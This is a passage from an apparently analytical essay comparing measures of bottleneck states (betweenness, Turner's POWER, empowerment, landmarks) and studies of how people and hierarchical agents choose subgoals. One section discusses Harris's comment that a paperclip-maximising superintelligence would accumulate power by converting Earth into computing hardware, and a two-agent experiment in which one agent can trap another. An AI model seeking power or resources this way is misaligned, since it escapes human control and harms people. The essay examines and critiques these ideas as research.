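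Network researchers call this sum decay centrality, and the switch at 2/3 follows a general pattern. *On Decay Centrality* (Tsakas, 2016) proves that the states with the highest decay centrality are among those with the most neighbours when the decay factor is low enough, and among those with the highest closeness when it is high enough. In simulated networks, a single threshold nearly always separated the two cases. Tsakas suggests 1/2 as a rule of thumb for this threshold. That is slightly wrong on the nine-state map, but the loss in POWER is small. At γ = 0.6, for example, the rule selects the door, with a POWER of 0.733, over a4, with 0.742.

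As the factor approaches 1, the differences disappear. According to *Centrality Measures in Networks* (2016), decay centrality then measures only the size of the connected part of the network that contains a state, and all nine states are in the same part.

The results are similar with independent uniform rewards, the distribution Turner used for the candy game. When γ is close to 0, POWER is the average of the best reward within one step: 3/4 at the door, 4/5 at a1 and 5/6 at a4. When γ is close to 1, the agent goes to the best of the nine states and stays there. The highest of nine such rewards averages 9/10, so every state's POWER approaches that value.

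Just below that limit, the door has the highest POWER by a narrow margin. Each state the agent crosses on its way to the best state gives a reward that is on average 0.45 lower than the best one. From the door, six of the nine possible destinations have one state in the way, so the average loss is 6/9 × 0.45 = 0.30. The average loss is 0.35 from a4 and 0.60 from a1. POWER spreads this loss over the agent's whole future, so each state's POWER is below 9/10 by about its loss times 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the door's lead over a4 is less than 0.001.

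### A one-way door and spending power

Suppose the door opens only from room a, so the agent can go from a4 to d and from d to b4 but can't return. Trips in the two directions have to be counted separately, and the only trips left between the rooms go from a to b. All 16 of these pass through the door, while 15 trips pass through each of a4 and b4, so the door still has the highest betweenness.

The doorway's POWER is now lower than a4's. With independent uniform rewards and γ near 1, an agent at a4 can still choose the best of nine states, so its POWER is 9/10. An agent in the doorway can choose among five states (the doorway and the four states of room b), so its POWER is 5/6. Once it is in room b, this falls to 4/5. Empowerment changes in the same direction. From the doorway, the agent has two possible positions after one step and five after any larger number. From a4, it has five after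 one step, six after two and nine after three, so the doorway's empowerment is no longer higher than a4's at any horizon.

Going through the door is still optimal for most goals. An agent at a4 should enter whenever the highest reward is in d or room b, which is the case for 5/9 of reward functions. The share was the same when the door opened both ways (for γ just below 1), so removing the way back lowers the door's POWER without changing the share of goals for which entering is optimal.

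Turner and colleagues introduce their definition with the saying "money is power", and the comparison fits the one-way door. Money helps with many goals largely because its owner can exchange it for particular things, and the owner has less of it afterwards. An agent that goes through the door spends POWER in the same sense, giving up room a to get closer to what it wants in room b. If its goal is fixed, it loses nothing by the exchange. Among the reward functions for which it enters, the best reward still averages 9/10, because the location of the highest reward is independent of its size. The agent is worse off only if its goal changes afterwards, when it has four states to choose from instead of nine. An agent that expects to learn its goal later should therefore wait at a4.

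The theorems give their clearest results at forks where each action leads to its own set of final states. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The choice at a4 is not one of them, because an agent that stays in room a can still enter the doorway later. If the agent had to choose once and for all between the four states of room a and the five beyond, its POWER would be 4/5 after choosing room a and 5/6 after choosing the states beyond. Entering would then give it more POWER than staying, and would also be optimal for most goals. Whether crossing a bottleneck reduces POWER therefore depends on which states the agent could still reach if it didn't cross.

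### A bypass, and the blocking test

Let the door open both ways again, and add a passage around it with two new states, e and f. The agent can now go from a4 to e, then f, then b4, which is one step longer than going through the door. No shortest trip between the rooms uses the passage, so among the original nine states the betweenness scores are unchanged at 16, 15 and 0. (If e and f also count as places to start or finish, the door stays at 16 but a4 rises to 22, because it is the way into the passage from room a.)

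Yet the door matters far less than it did without the passage. Blocking it now makes each of the 16 trips between the rooms one step longer, where before it made them all impossible. For an agent at a1 with γ = 0.9 and a goal worth 1 at b2, blocking the door reduces the value of the goal from 0.656 to 0.590 with the passage and to zero without it.

POWER shows the same contrast when compared before and after the door is blocked. For a farsighted agent in room a with uniform rewards, losing the only door reduces POWER from 9/10 to 4/5. With the passage there are eleven states, and blocking the door reduces POWER only from 11/12 to 10/11, a loss of less than 0.01 that arises solely because the agent can no longer choose to stay in the doorway. For bottlenecks, the change in POWER when a state is closed is often more useful than the POWER of the state itself, because it measures how much the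 agent depends on the state rather than how good it is to be there.

The test also reverses the order of the door and a4. Blocking a4 makes 15 trips between the original states impossible with or without the passage. After the passage opens, the door has higher betweenness than a4 but is convenient, not essential. An agent in one of room a's inner states must still pass through a4 to leave the room.

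Newman objects to the usual betweenness measure for a related reason, which is that it counts only the shortest paths and ignores others that are barely longer. His alternative counts how often a random walk from one state to another passes through a given state, with crossings in opposite directions cancelling out. He proves that this equals the current through that state when every link is an identical resistor. Between a4 and b4, the door has a resistance of 2 and the passage a resistance of 3, so the door carries 3/5 of the current and the passage 2/5. The door's score for trips between the rooms drops from 16 to 9.6, and e and f get 6.4 each. Newman places the two measures at opposite ends of a range. Shortest-path betweenness describes messages that follow the ideal route, while random-walk betweenness describes messages that move with no information about where their target is. An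 agent that has only begun to explore is nearer the random-walk end, so for it the passage is a significant alternative to the door from the start.

### Landmarks

Research on automated planning has a strict version of the indispensable state, called a landmark. A planner takes a starting situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every successful plan.

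For a trip from a1 to b2 on the original map, being at a4, at d and at b4 are all landmarks. So are being at a1 and at b2, but *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) classes such facts as trivial because the problem already states them. Its example closely resembles the doorway: in a smart home divided into cells, an agent going from k2 to ba3 must visit h3 and ba1, whichever path it takes.

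On the original map, a state's betweenness equals the number of pairs for which it is a non-trivial landmark. This number is 16 for the door, 15 for a4 and 0 for a1. Once the passage is added, the door's betweenness stays at 16, but the door is no longer a landmark for any trip between the other original states. Being at d or e is still a landmark for every trip from room a to room b, because the agent must cross at one of them.

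A landmark is a fact, and the same fact can be true in many states. Hoffmann and colleagues use a puzzle in which block C has to go on top of block A, but block D is on top of C. C can't be picked up until its top is clear, so "C is clear" is a landmark, wherever the other blocks are. Having enough money can also be a landmark. If the door had a toll of one dollar, every successful plan would include a moment when the agent had at least a dollar, though it might have got the dollar in many different places. A bottleneck method that looks for individual states could miss this landmark.

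When a map lists every state, a simple test for whether a state is a landmark is to delete it and check whether the agent can still reach the goal. But planners usually work from a compact list of facts and rules, which can describe an enormous number of states. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that testing for a landmark is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Their program therefore uses approximations to find landmarks.

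Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025), in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, extend the definition to MDPs. A condition is a landmark if it holds at some point in every history that ends at the goal, whatever policy the agent follows. To find landmarks, they replace each uncertain action with one deterministic action per possible outcome, then apply existing methods to the result. This discards the probabilities. Strict necessity is a poor guide to behaviour when the only alternative is very bad. Suppose an agent at a3 could push through the wall to b3, but succeeded only once in a thousand tries. The door would stop being a landmark for trips between the rooms, because a successful history could now avoid it, but its betweenness would still be 16 if path lengths were measured in expected steps.

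Even a true landmark can be a bad thing to reach too soon. Suppose the door is one-way again, and the agent has to bring a cup from a2 to b2. Every successful plan goes through the door, but an agent that goes there before fetching the cup can never succeed. Chan and colleagues warn of this danger in treating landmarks as subgoals: reaching one may leave the agent in a state from which it can't reach later landmarks or the goal. Their planner, LAMP, therefore scores each action by a weighted average,

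α · Q(landmark) + (1 − α) · Q(goal)

where each Q is an estimate of how good the action is for that purpose and α, between 0 and 1, sets how greedily the agent pursues the next landmark. LAMP did significantly better than the standard planner it extends, UCT, in five of six benchmark problems. No single value of α was best for all of them. In the cup problem, a high α could be disastrous if the planner didn't know that the cup has to come first.

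### A state with no way in

Suppose we add a tenth state, m, from which the agent can go directly to any of the original nine but can't return once it leaves. The opening menu of a video game can work like this, if the player may start in any room. By most of the measures, m is the best state on the map. The agent can be in any of ten states after one step, counting m itself, so m has log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of empowerment. Its POWER with uniform rewards is 10/11 at every discount rate. This is the most any state can have, because Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can't exceed the average of the highest reward in the environment, and that a state reaches this limit if the agent can get from it to every state in one step and stay there.

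The betweenness of m is zero because no trip between two other states can include it. It can't be a subgoal either, because Bostrom's thesis is about things that help an agent when it attains them, and no agent can attain m.

The one-way door lies on more trips than any other state, but an agent loses POWER by entering it. An agent has more options at the menu state, m, than anywhere else, although m lies on no trips.

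### Computed maps of POWER

In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, published computed maps of POWER in *Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems*. Simon Suo helped with the code. The agent moved around grids and mazes, and could also stay in place. The rewards were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the program calculated the optimal policy for each sampled reward function. Gladstone AI later released the software as POWERplay so that others could repeat the experiments.

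In a three-by-three grid, POWER was highest in the centre. In a maze, with a shortsighted agent (γ = 0.01), it was highest at junctions, where it was about equal, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. This agrees with the nine-state map, where a shortsighted agent has less POWER at the door than anywhere else. A doorway one square wide has one exit on each side, so by this measure it counts as a corridor.

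With γ = 0.99, the highest POWER was concentrated in a few states near the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. One is at least ten steps from the bottom right corner, while the other is at most seven steps from anywhere in the maze. Only the farsighted agent has noticeably more reason to prefer the second. The same shift appeared in an irregular grid of 220 cells. It parallels Tsakas's result that neighbours matter most when the decay factor is low and closeness matters most when it is high.

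Harris suggests that this concentration hints at competition, since several farsighted agents might want the same few central states, but the maps make this inference look stronger than it is. In the animation that shows POWER changing with γ, the colours run from the lowest value in each frame to the highest, so a tiny difference can look as big as a large one. At γ = 0.99, Turner and colleagues' bound on reversible moves limits the difference between neighbouring cells to 0.01. A farsighted agent shut out of the best cell in such a maze loses very little, because extra steps matter little to it. Central states would be worth competing for if access to them were irreversible, or if one agent could use them to keep others out.

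The second possibility came up in Harris's later experiments with two agents. One agent could trap the other in a dead-end corridor by standing at the entrance, but this meant giving up its own freedom to move. In the case Harris describes, the first agent preferred to keep its own choices open, though the option of trapping the other still had value for it. The entrance is useful to the agent outside because it is a bottleneck for the agent inside.

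In reply to a comment on the post, Harris describes how a superintelligent AI that wants only paperclips might behave. It would first accumulate POWER, perhaps by converting the Earth into computing hardware, and then use it to make paperclips. Harris writes that the converted Earth would have high POWER because it is a common "way station" for agents that want paperclips, thumbtacks or pencils, and that "this is what high POWER means". This explanation conflates two properties, as the menu m and the one-way door show. Betweenness measures whether a state is a way station, meaning that many routes pass through it, while high POWER requires only that many goals be achievable from the state. A planet of computers might well have both properties, but each would need a separate argument.

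Harris proposes testing the idea by recording an agent's POWER at each state on its way to a goal and checking whether POWER first rises and then falls. This can be done by hand on the original nine-state map for an agent going from a1 to b2, using the single random goal with γ = 0.9 and the one-way door with uniform rewards and γ near 1.

| State on the route | Two-way door, γ = 0.9 | One-way door, γ near 1 |
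|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| a4 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| d | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| b4 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| b2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

With the two-way door, POWER rises and then falls, peaking at the door (0.933, against 0.926 on either side). But the agent at b2 has only moved to a less central position, and it can always walk back. With the one-way door, POWER never rises, because the agent can already reach every state from the start. Harris expects a pure maximiser to end with zero POWER, which can't be literally true under uniform rewards, since even a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2.

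The same comment also applies the case of m to people. If power means having choices available, and every decision in a finite life rules something out, then babies should have more power than adults. Harris agrees with the reasoning and suggests testing it by sending the agent to a permanent "death" state after a fixed number of turns. A baby resembles the menu because it has many futures ahead of it and no one older can return to infancy. But it can't yet carry out most of the plans open to it, so a version of POWER based on the policies an agent can produce would give a different result.

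The table sets out the question behind each measure, with its result on the original map when the door opens both ways.

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | How many shortest trips between other states pass through this state? | The door is first, just ahead of a4 and b4 |
| Closeness | How near is this state to all the others? | The door is first |
| Landmark | Is it impossible to reach this goal from this start without the state? | Yes for a4, d and b4 on a trip from a1 to b2 |
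| Blocking test | How much do agents lose if this state is closed? | Closing the door makes 16 trips impossible |
| Empowerment | How many outcomes can the agent reliably choose between within n steps? | The door is last for n = 1, first for n = 2, and level with every state from n = 4 |
| POWER | How well can an agent do from here, averaged over possible goals? | The door is last at low γ and narrowly first at high γ; all states tie in the limit |
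| Optimality probability | For what share of goals is this move the best one? | 5/9 for the move from a4 to the door, with γ near 1 |

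## Why would an agent with limited computation adopt bottlenecks as subgoals?

A planner with unlimited computation doesn't need subgoals, because it can work out the value of every state and choose the best action in each one. On the nine-state map, it will go through the door whenever the best route does, without storing the door as a subgoal. Most planners, however, have to search for a route, which takes time and memory.

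Suppose a planner considers three moves at every step and looks for a ten-step route by trying all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of moves. If it knows that a good route goes through a certain doorway at the halfway point, it can find the same route by looking for a five-step route to the doorway and another five-step route from there. That takes 2 × 3⁵ = 486 sequences, less than a hundredth as many.

Saving computation is a different reason for having an intermediate goal from the one behind power-seeking. Money and survival would help even a planner with unlimited computation, because they affect which outcomes it can bring about. Adopting the doorway as a subgoal doesn't let the planner bring about any new outcomes, and would be pointless if it had enough computation. It belongs under efficiency on Omohundro's list of drives. An agent short of computation could also try to acquire more, as the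 chess robot does, and that would be a way of gaining power.

Memory, planning time and information about the goal can all be costly, and each cost can favour different subgoals.

### Skills that shorten the description of behaviour

An agent can learn more slowly with the wrong skills than with none. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, simulated agents learning to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms. An agent with skills for reaching the doorways learned the shortest path much faster than one with only single actions. An agent with skills for reaching corners learned much more slowly than either.

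To explain the difference, Solway and colleagues asked which skills make it easiest to find solutions to a whole collection of tasks. The nine-state map can illustrate their answer. An agent that guesses its way from a1 to b2 must pick the right move from three at a1, four at a4, two at the door and four at b4, so it succeeds one time in 96. If it has a skill that takes it from anywhere in room a to the door, it chooses among four options at a1 (three moves and the skill), two at the door and four at b4, so it succeeds one time in 32.

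The skill also gives the agent one more option to choose from, so on a trip from a1 to a2 its chance of guessing correctly falls from one in three to one in four. We can add up these effects in bits, since a choice among n possibilities takes log₂ n bits to describe. Over all 72 trips between two different states, the skill saves about 24 bits on trips from a1, a2 and a3 to the door and beyond. The extra option adds about 11 bits and describing the skill adds about 7, so the net saving is about 6 bits. A skill for going to a1 would save nothing, since a1 is not on the way to any other state. The door skill would also save nothing if every task stayed within one room.

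Solway and colleagues do this calculation in a more general form. For each set of skills, they calculate what share of the agent's possible policies would produce the right behaviour in every task. They prove that the set with the largest share also gives the shortest description of that behaviour and the lowest average (geometric mean) number of attempts to discover it. Across the four hierarchies they compared in the four-room grid, the average number of attempts ranged from 685 to 65,947, and the hierarchy with doorways as subgoals needed the fewest. In the Towers of Hanoi, the best hierarchy divides the puzzle into three regions, one for each position of the largest disk.

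A learner could not directly apply this standard for judging hierarchies, because the calculation needs the solutions to all the tasks in advance. The calculation also depends on the goal distribution. Solway and colleagues used every trip between two states, as betweenness with equal weights does. For some choices among equally short paths, the best hierarchy in the four-room grid also included a state near the middle of a room. They regarded this as an accident of the paths chosen, and avoided it by selecting paths that used each link about as often as its betweenness predicts. Their method therefore agrees with betweenness partly because they used betweenness to select the paths.

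### Four experiments with people

Solway and colleagues then tested whether people divide up new environments in the same way. In the first experiment, 40 participants learned the layout of a town with ten locations, each with exactly three neighbours. They learned it without a map, by practising picking out the neighbours of one location after another for 40 to 55 minutes. They then chose a site for a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere while making deliveries. The town had two halves joined by a single link. After adjustment for chance, participants made the two locations at the ends of this link their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others.

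It is impressive that people could find the link from local information alone, but the bus stop is a poor test of betweenness. A stop that people can reach from anywhere is useful if it is near the possible destinations, and closeness measures this. In this town the same two locations also have the highest closeness, so the experiment can't show which property people were responding to.

The next two experiments tested how people plan once they know the bottleneck. Participants learned a town of 19 locations with a single bottleneck and could look at a map from time to time. In one experiment, ten people had to click either the locations along a shortest route, in any order, or just one of them. They tended to click the bottleneck first, even though they would reach it only partway through the trip. In the other, 21 people had to say whether they would pass through a particular location on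 a trip between two others. They were right 98% of the time and answered faster when that location was the bottleneck, whether the correct answer was yes or no. Both results suggest people work out which region they have to get to before they plan individual steps.

In the last experiment, 35 people solved Towers of Hanoi puzzles with three disks. Some puzzles had two solutions of equal length, one of which crossed between regions once and the other twice. Seventeen people usually took the route with one crossing and seven usually took the other. Solway and colleagues had predicted this preference because keeping subgoals in memory takes effort. The two routes were otherwise equally good, so the result suggests that people use bottlenecks to simplify planning and avoid passing through more of them than they need to.

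### Trading good routes against planning time

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, put the cost of planning directly into the definition of a good subgoal. They give the example of someone who has to go from work to the post office, a route they rarely take. It may be easier to plan a route to a familiar café and then a route from there, even if the result is slightly longer. For a planner that goes from s to a subgoal z, they define the value of that part of the plan as

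R(s, z) = E[ −(length of the route) − (time taken to find it) ]

The planner chooses the sequence of subgoals with the highest total value, but it can also head straight for the goal. The best set of subgoals gives the highest average value over all the tasks the planner might face. This saving doesn't depend on reusing a skill, unlike the one Solway and colleagues calculate, so a subgoal can be worthwhile even for a single trip.

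The best subgoals depend on how the planner searches. In a small grid, setting a subgoal halfway along the route reduced the work of two systematic search methods. It increased the work of a planner that moved at random until it reached the goal, because a random walk often gets there without passing through the halfway point. POWER and betweenness depend on the environment and the assumed goals, not on the search method.

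Correa and colleagues compared the subgoals that different theories select in all 11,117 connected networks of eight states. For a planner that uses iterative deepening, which searches all short routes before longer ones and needs little memory, the best subgoals corresponded closely to the states with high betweenness. For a random walk, they corresponded to the states with the most neighbours.

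The experiment used 30 of these networks, and the analysis included 806 people, excluding those who navigated inefficiently. Each person made 30 longer trips around one network, seeing only the connections of their current location. The locations appeared in random positions around a circle, so distances on the screen did not reveal the layout. People often pass through central states, which makes betweenness hard to separate from familiarity. Correa and colleagues therefore added one-step trips that increased visits to other states.

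Participants then answered 21 questions. For each of ten trips, they chose a location they would visit along the way, and later said which location, if any, they would set as a subgoal. In the final question, they said where they would like to be able to teleport. The table shows how much each theory improved on the assumption that people chose at random. The figures are likelihood-ratio statistics, and higher is better.

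| Theory | Named as a subgoal | Chosen along the way | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Shortest description (the 2014 theory) | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Number of visits | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Number of neighbours | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
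| A version of *Q-Cut* | 1,504 | 1,236 | 1 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Betweenness predicted people's answers best on all three kinds of question, ahead of the theory that Correa and colleagues proposed. They suggest that people use something like betweenness as a shortcut for minimising the computation that planning requires. It is unclear how people estimate betweenness, because calculating it exactly requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of states. Visit counts fitted the answers less well, though they would be an easy substitute because people would only need to remember which places they had visited most often.

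The evidence comes mostly from people's own reports. They had read in the instructions that setting subgoals might help, so the study is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they plan with subgoals at all. The reports were modestly related to behaviour. When people had earlier chosen among several equally short routes, their choice was consistent with the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. People who named subgoals more often also took somewhat shorter routes (a correlation of −0.29 with path length).

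### The best skills are hard to find

*Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) measures planning time as the number of passes needed by value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. On each pass, the algorithm updates its estimate of every state's value using the estimates for the states one move away. The effect of a reward therefore spreads one move per pass, so a state 20 moves from the goal takes about 20 passes to get the right value.

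A skill that leads directly to the goal lets information about the goal's value spread to other states in fewer passes. When the goal on the nine-state map is b2, value iteration without skills takes four passes to reach the correct value for every state. It takes three with a skill from the door to b2, and two with a skill from a4 to b2. Starting at a4, the state beside the door, works better here because the planner needs a4's value to compute the values of a1, a2 and a3.

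Jinnai and colleagues prove that choosing the best set of such skills is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. Their proof shows that an efficient algorithm for choosing skills would also solve the set-cover problem, in which the goal is to cover every item on a list with as few of the available groups as possible. The items here are states, and each skill covers the states whose values it helps to settle quickly. Adding the most useful skill at each stage can also miss the best set, because the best single skill may not belong to the best pair.

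Jinnai and colleagues found the best sets of up to four skills in an 11 × 11 grid with four rooms by checking every possibility. The best skills started close to the bottleneck states. Skills that started at the four states with the highest betweenness did almost as well, especially when the planner was allowed only a few skills. This comparison slightly favors betweenness, because for each number of skills they reported the best subset of those four.

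These results are encouraging for bottleneck heuristics in room environments, but they don't guarantee that the heuristics work in general. Betweenness can be computed efficiently, so it can't always pick out the best skills unless P = NP. Jinnai and colleagues give approximation algorithms with guarantees for deterministic environments, but these take more computation than solving the original problem, so they are mainly useful for checking how good a heuristic is. Unusually, the skills in the experiment start at the bottlenecks and all end at the one final goal.

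Different skills are best when the agent doesn't know where the reward is. In *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019) looked for skills that reduce cover time, the time a random walk needs to visit every state. Their method connects the two states that are furthest apart, then repeats. In a four-room grid, eight such skills reduced the average cover time from about 1,095 steps to 672. An agent searching for an unknown reward may therefore do better with subgoals at the far ends of the map than in its doorways.

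### Where an agent has to consult its goal

Information about the goal can also be costly. On a familiar drive, a person can follow the usual route out of habit and needs to think about the destination only at certain turnings. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, trained agents to behave in this way by maximising

J = E[r] − β · I(A; G | S)

Here r is the reward, I(A; G | S) is the information that the agent's action A carries about its goal G given the state S, and β sets the size of the penalty on this information. If agents with different goals would all take the same action in a state, the information there is zero. The penalty therefore pushes the agent towards a default policy that serves many goals, and the agent departs from it only where that brings enough extra reward. Goyal and colleagues call the states where the agent departs from the default policy decision states.

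They argue that decision states make better subgoals than bottlenecks. In a T-shaped maze, an agent starts at the bottom, and the goal is at either the left or right end of the top bar. Every state lies on a rewarded route, so by some definitions they are all bottlenecks, but only the junction is a decision state. This objection works against methods that look for states common to successful trajectories, but it is weaker against betweenness that weights all pairs of states equally. If the stem and the two arms each have three squares, the junction lies between 27 pairs of other squares, while the squares next to it each lie between only 14.

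The door has the highest betweenness on the nine-state map, but it is where the agent needs the least information about its goal. Suppose the agent may be in any state, and each of the other eight is equally likely to be its goal. At the door it needs to know only which room the goal is in, which is one bit. At a4 it has to choose between the door and the three other states in its room, which takes 1.55 bits, and at a1 it needs 1.06 bits. If the agent always starts in room a, it needs no information about the goal at the door, because it passes through the door only to reach the other room.

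The decision states on this map are therefore the junctions beside the door, which agrees with the choice of b4 in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*. At the door, agents with different goals mostly behave alike. This makes the doorway a better example of instrumental convergence than the junctions, because the default policy consists of the behaviour that many goals share. A decision state is where agents with different goals start to act differently. A doorway can still be one if several routes separate there, or if the agent has to decide whether to turn back.

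The information penalty helped agents in unfamiliar environments. In one test, agents trained on smaller rooms and then looked for an object in nine connected rooms. In the easier version, the agent with the penalty found the object 81% of the time, compared with 56% for a standard agent and 44% for an agent with the same network but no penalty. It had learned to head straight from doorway to doorway. In mazes where it could see less, it learned to follow the walls. The penalty can therefore change the route an agent takes, as well as reveal where it has to make a decision.

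Goyal and colleagues also gave new agents a bonus for visiting decision states, and this bonus shrank as the number of visits increased. In five-room mazes, these agents reached the goal 85% of the time, compared with 54% for agents given a curiosity-based bonus and 0% for agents rewarded only for visiting rarely visited states. Goyal and colleagues take this success as support for decision states over bottlenecks, but none of the methods they compared here used bottlenecks.

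### Subgoals without a goal

*InfoBot* needs a designer to supply goals and rewards. Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *IR-VIC*, replaced them with skills that the agent invents for itself. The agent picks a skill Ω at random and follows it for a fixed number of steps, ending in a final state S_f. Training maximises

I(Ω; S_f) − β · Σ I(Ω; Aₜ | Sₜ)

The first term is the empowerment of the skills. The second is a penalty for consulting the chosen skill, summed over all steps. The subgoals are the states where the agent still has to consult the skill.

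The penalty can't remove all of this information without also removing the agent's control. Modhe and colleagues prove that the empowerment of the skills never exceeds the total information in the second term (without the factor β). Suppose four exits lie beyond two successive forks. To reach any exit reliably, the agent needs two bits, and it can use one at each fork and none in the corridors. If β is too high, the agent gives up control to save information, and in some tests it learned no distinct skills.

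The method maximises what Ji and colleagues call effective empowerment, so the resulting subgoals need not be states of high empowerment. They are states where the agent's choice of skill affects its next action. *IR-VIC* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, averages the size of this effect over random starting points and skills, so a state stands out if the agent makes a decision there on many of the trips that pass through it.

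Modhe and colleagues tested these subgoals by rewarding new agents for visiting them. After training in mazes of two rooms, the agents had to find a goal in mazes of six much larger rooms, and they succeeded 92.9% of the time. Agents given a bonus for rarely visited states succeeded 86.8% of the time, and those given a bonus with extra weight on corners and doorways succeeded 85.9%. This is the closest available test of decision states against doorways, but the last bonus also favored corners. Corners are poor subgoals by most of the measures considered so far, so including them may have hidden a benefit from the doorways.

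The same study also weakens the earlier evidence for *InfoBot*. Modhe and colleagues reimplemented it and trained all the agents for about ten times as many steps. In five-room mazes, the simple bonus for rarely visited states then succeeded 99.7% of the time, compared with 79.1% for *InfoBot*. Much of the original advantage seems to have come from stopping training early. Faster learning is still useful when computation is limited, but decision states were not essential for solving these mazes.

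### The right doorway by the wrong route

A subgoal that makes planning easier in one environment can make it harder in another. In their 2022 paper on reward-respecting subtasks, Sutton and colleagues argue that most methods train a skill to reach a bottleneck without considering the reward received on the way. They demonstrate the problem in a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent receives a reward of 1 at a goal in the second room, but the direct route to the hallway crosses a region where each step gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.99, the best route goes around this region and has a value of about 0.843.

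The planner was given one of two skills, both of which ended in the hallway. The first took the shortest path, through the costly region, while the second took account of the original rewards and went around it. Planning with the second skill was much faster than planning with single actions alone, but planning with the first was slower than planning with no skill. One possible reason is that the planner had five choices to consider in each state instead of four. Another is that the shortest-path skill was rarely part of a good route. Skills that took account of the original rewards also did better in the broader comparison.

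The demonstration shows that a planner needs a good way of reaching the hallway as well as the hallway as a subgoal. Both skills had the same subgoal, so the result doesn't count against choosing it. This problem doesn't arise in the studies of human planning, because every step in their tasks carries about the same penalty, so the shortest route is best. A skill that takes the original reward into account is also less general. If the penalised region is a patch of mud that every task has to avoid, the planner can reuse the skill for all of them, but if the region is penalised in only one task, the detour will waste time in the others.

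To train such a skill, Sutton and colleagues keep the original reward and add a bonus for stopping in a state with a chosen feature, such as being in the hallway. The bonus must make the subtask differ from the main task, or the agent would learn the same behaviour twice. They recommend choosing features whose contribution to a state's value is sometimes high and sometimes low, and basing the bonus on one of the higher values, so that the agent can learn the skill in advance and use it when the feature becomes valuable. By this standard, a skill for reaching the hallway is worth learning if the agent's reasons for going there change over time. If the hallway's value never changed, the agent could learn that value once and would not need to replan.

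## Which intermediate goals do trained hierarchical agents adopt?

A doorway is a good subgoal for an agent with limited computation, but a learning agent may not adopt it. Menache and colleagues' agent and Value Power Strength, the method based on random rewards, both have a built-in rule that makes them seek doorways. Testing whether bottlenecks attract learners requires an agent whose designers don't specify where its skills should lead, so that its subgoals emerge in training.

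### Bottlenecks that designers build in

*A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, the 2025 comparison in which bottleneck skills usually did worse than eigenoptions, mixed two benefits of skills in its main test. Skills take the agent to new places, and they help with credit assignment, working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. A second experiment isolated credit assignment. The agent could take only single actions while it learned, but it still updated its estimate of each skill's value. After every episode, the experimenters let it use the skills and counted its steps to the goal. It had eight bottleneck skills in the four-room mazes and 24 in the nine-room mazes.

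Eigenoptions again led to faster progress at first, but the agent could then stay on a roundabout route for longer. According to the study, this is because bottleneck skills tend to be shorter and every solution to these tasks goes through a doorway, so the doorway skills are part of the best route. When the agent had to discover eigenoptions as it learned, in a few runs it overestimated the value of some new skills and switched between them, missing a goal it had already come close to. A wrongly chosen skill does more harm than a wrongly chosen action because the agent follows it for many steps.

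*MO2* (Salter, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to learn bottleneck skills from recordings of earlier tasks. It was developed for simulated robots, whose possible states a program can't list. The program learns skills that reproduce the recorded behaviour and end in predictable places. It is trained to keep the uncertainty about where each skill will end low, summed over all the switches between skills in an episode.

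For example, suppose the recorded routes all pass through a door and then fan out to four exits. If one skill covers the whole trip, it could end at any of the four, which is an uncertainty of two bits. If one skill ends at the door and another continues to a particular exit, each might leave an uncertainty of 0.1 bits, for a total of 0.2. If the agent switched skills at each of ten steps, with 0.1 bits each time, the total would be one bit, so switching once, at the door, gives the lowest total of the three.

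The method did far better than the others in the comparison on AntMaze, a long maze task with few rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. It has no explicit test for doorways, but Salter and colleagues designed its objective to make skills switch at bottlenecks, so it belongs with the built-in methods. The skills it learns also depend on the recorded tasks. Salter and colleagues assume that the recordings contain every skill the new tasks will require. If none of the recorded routes used a particular door, nothing would lead the program to create a skill that ends there.

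### How option-critic learns when to stop

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, set out to learn options without subgoals or subgoal rewards. The designer chooses only the number of options. Training gradually adjusts each option's policy and termination condition to increase the task reward. Later methods have outperformed this one, though *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) still uses its termination rule. The method is worth examining because its agents have no built-in reason to favour bottlenecks.

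Suppose the agent is running option o when it arrives in state s′, where the option stops with probability β(s′). The value of its position is then

U(o, s′) = (1 − β(s′)) · Q(s′, o) + β(s′) · V(s′)

where Q(s′, o) is the value of carrying on with o and V(s′) is the value of choosing afresh. The difference between them, A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′), is the advantage of carrying on. The termination gradient gives the effect on the agent's total reward of a small change in ϑ, the parameters that determine β:

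−Σ μ(s′, o) · (∂β(s′)/∂ϑ) · A(s′, o)

The sum runs over all states and options, and μ(s′, o) measures how often the agent arrives in s′ while running o, with later arrivals counting for less. Training makes the option more likely to stop in s′ if the advantage is negative and less likely if it is positive.

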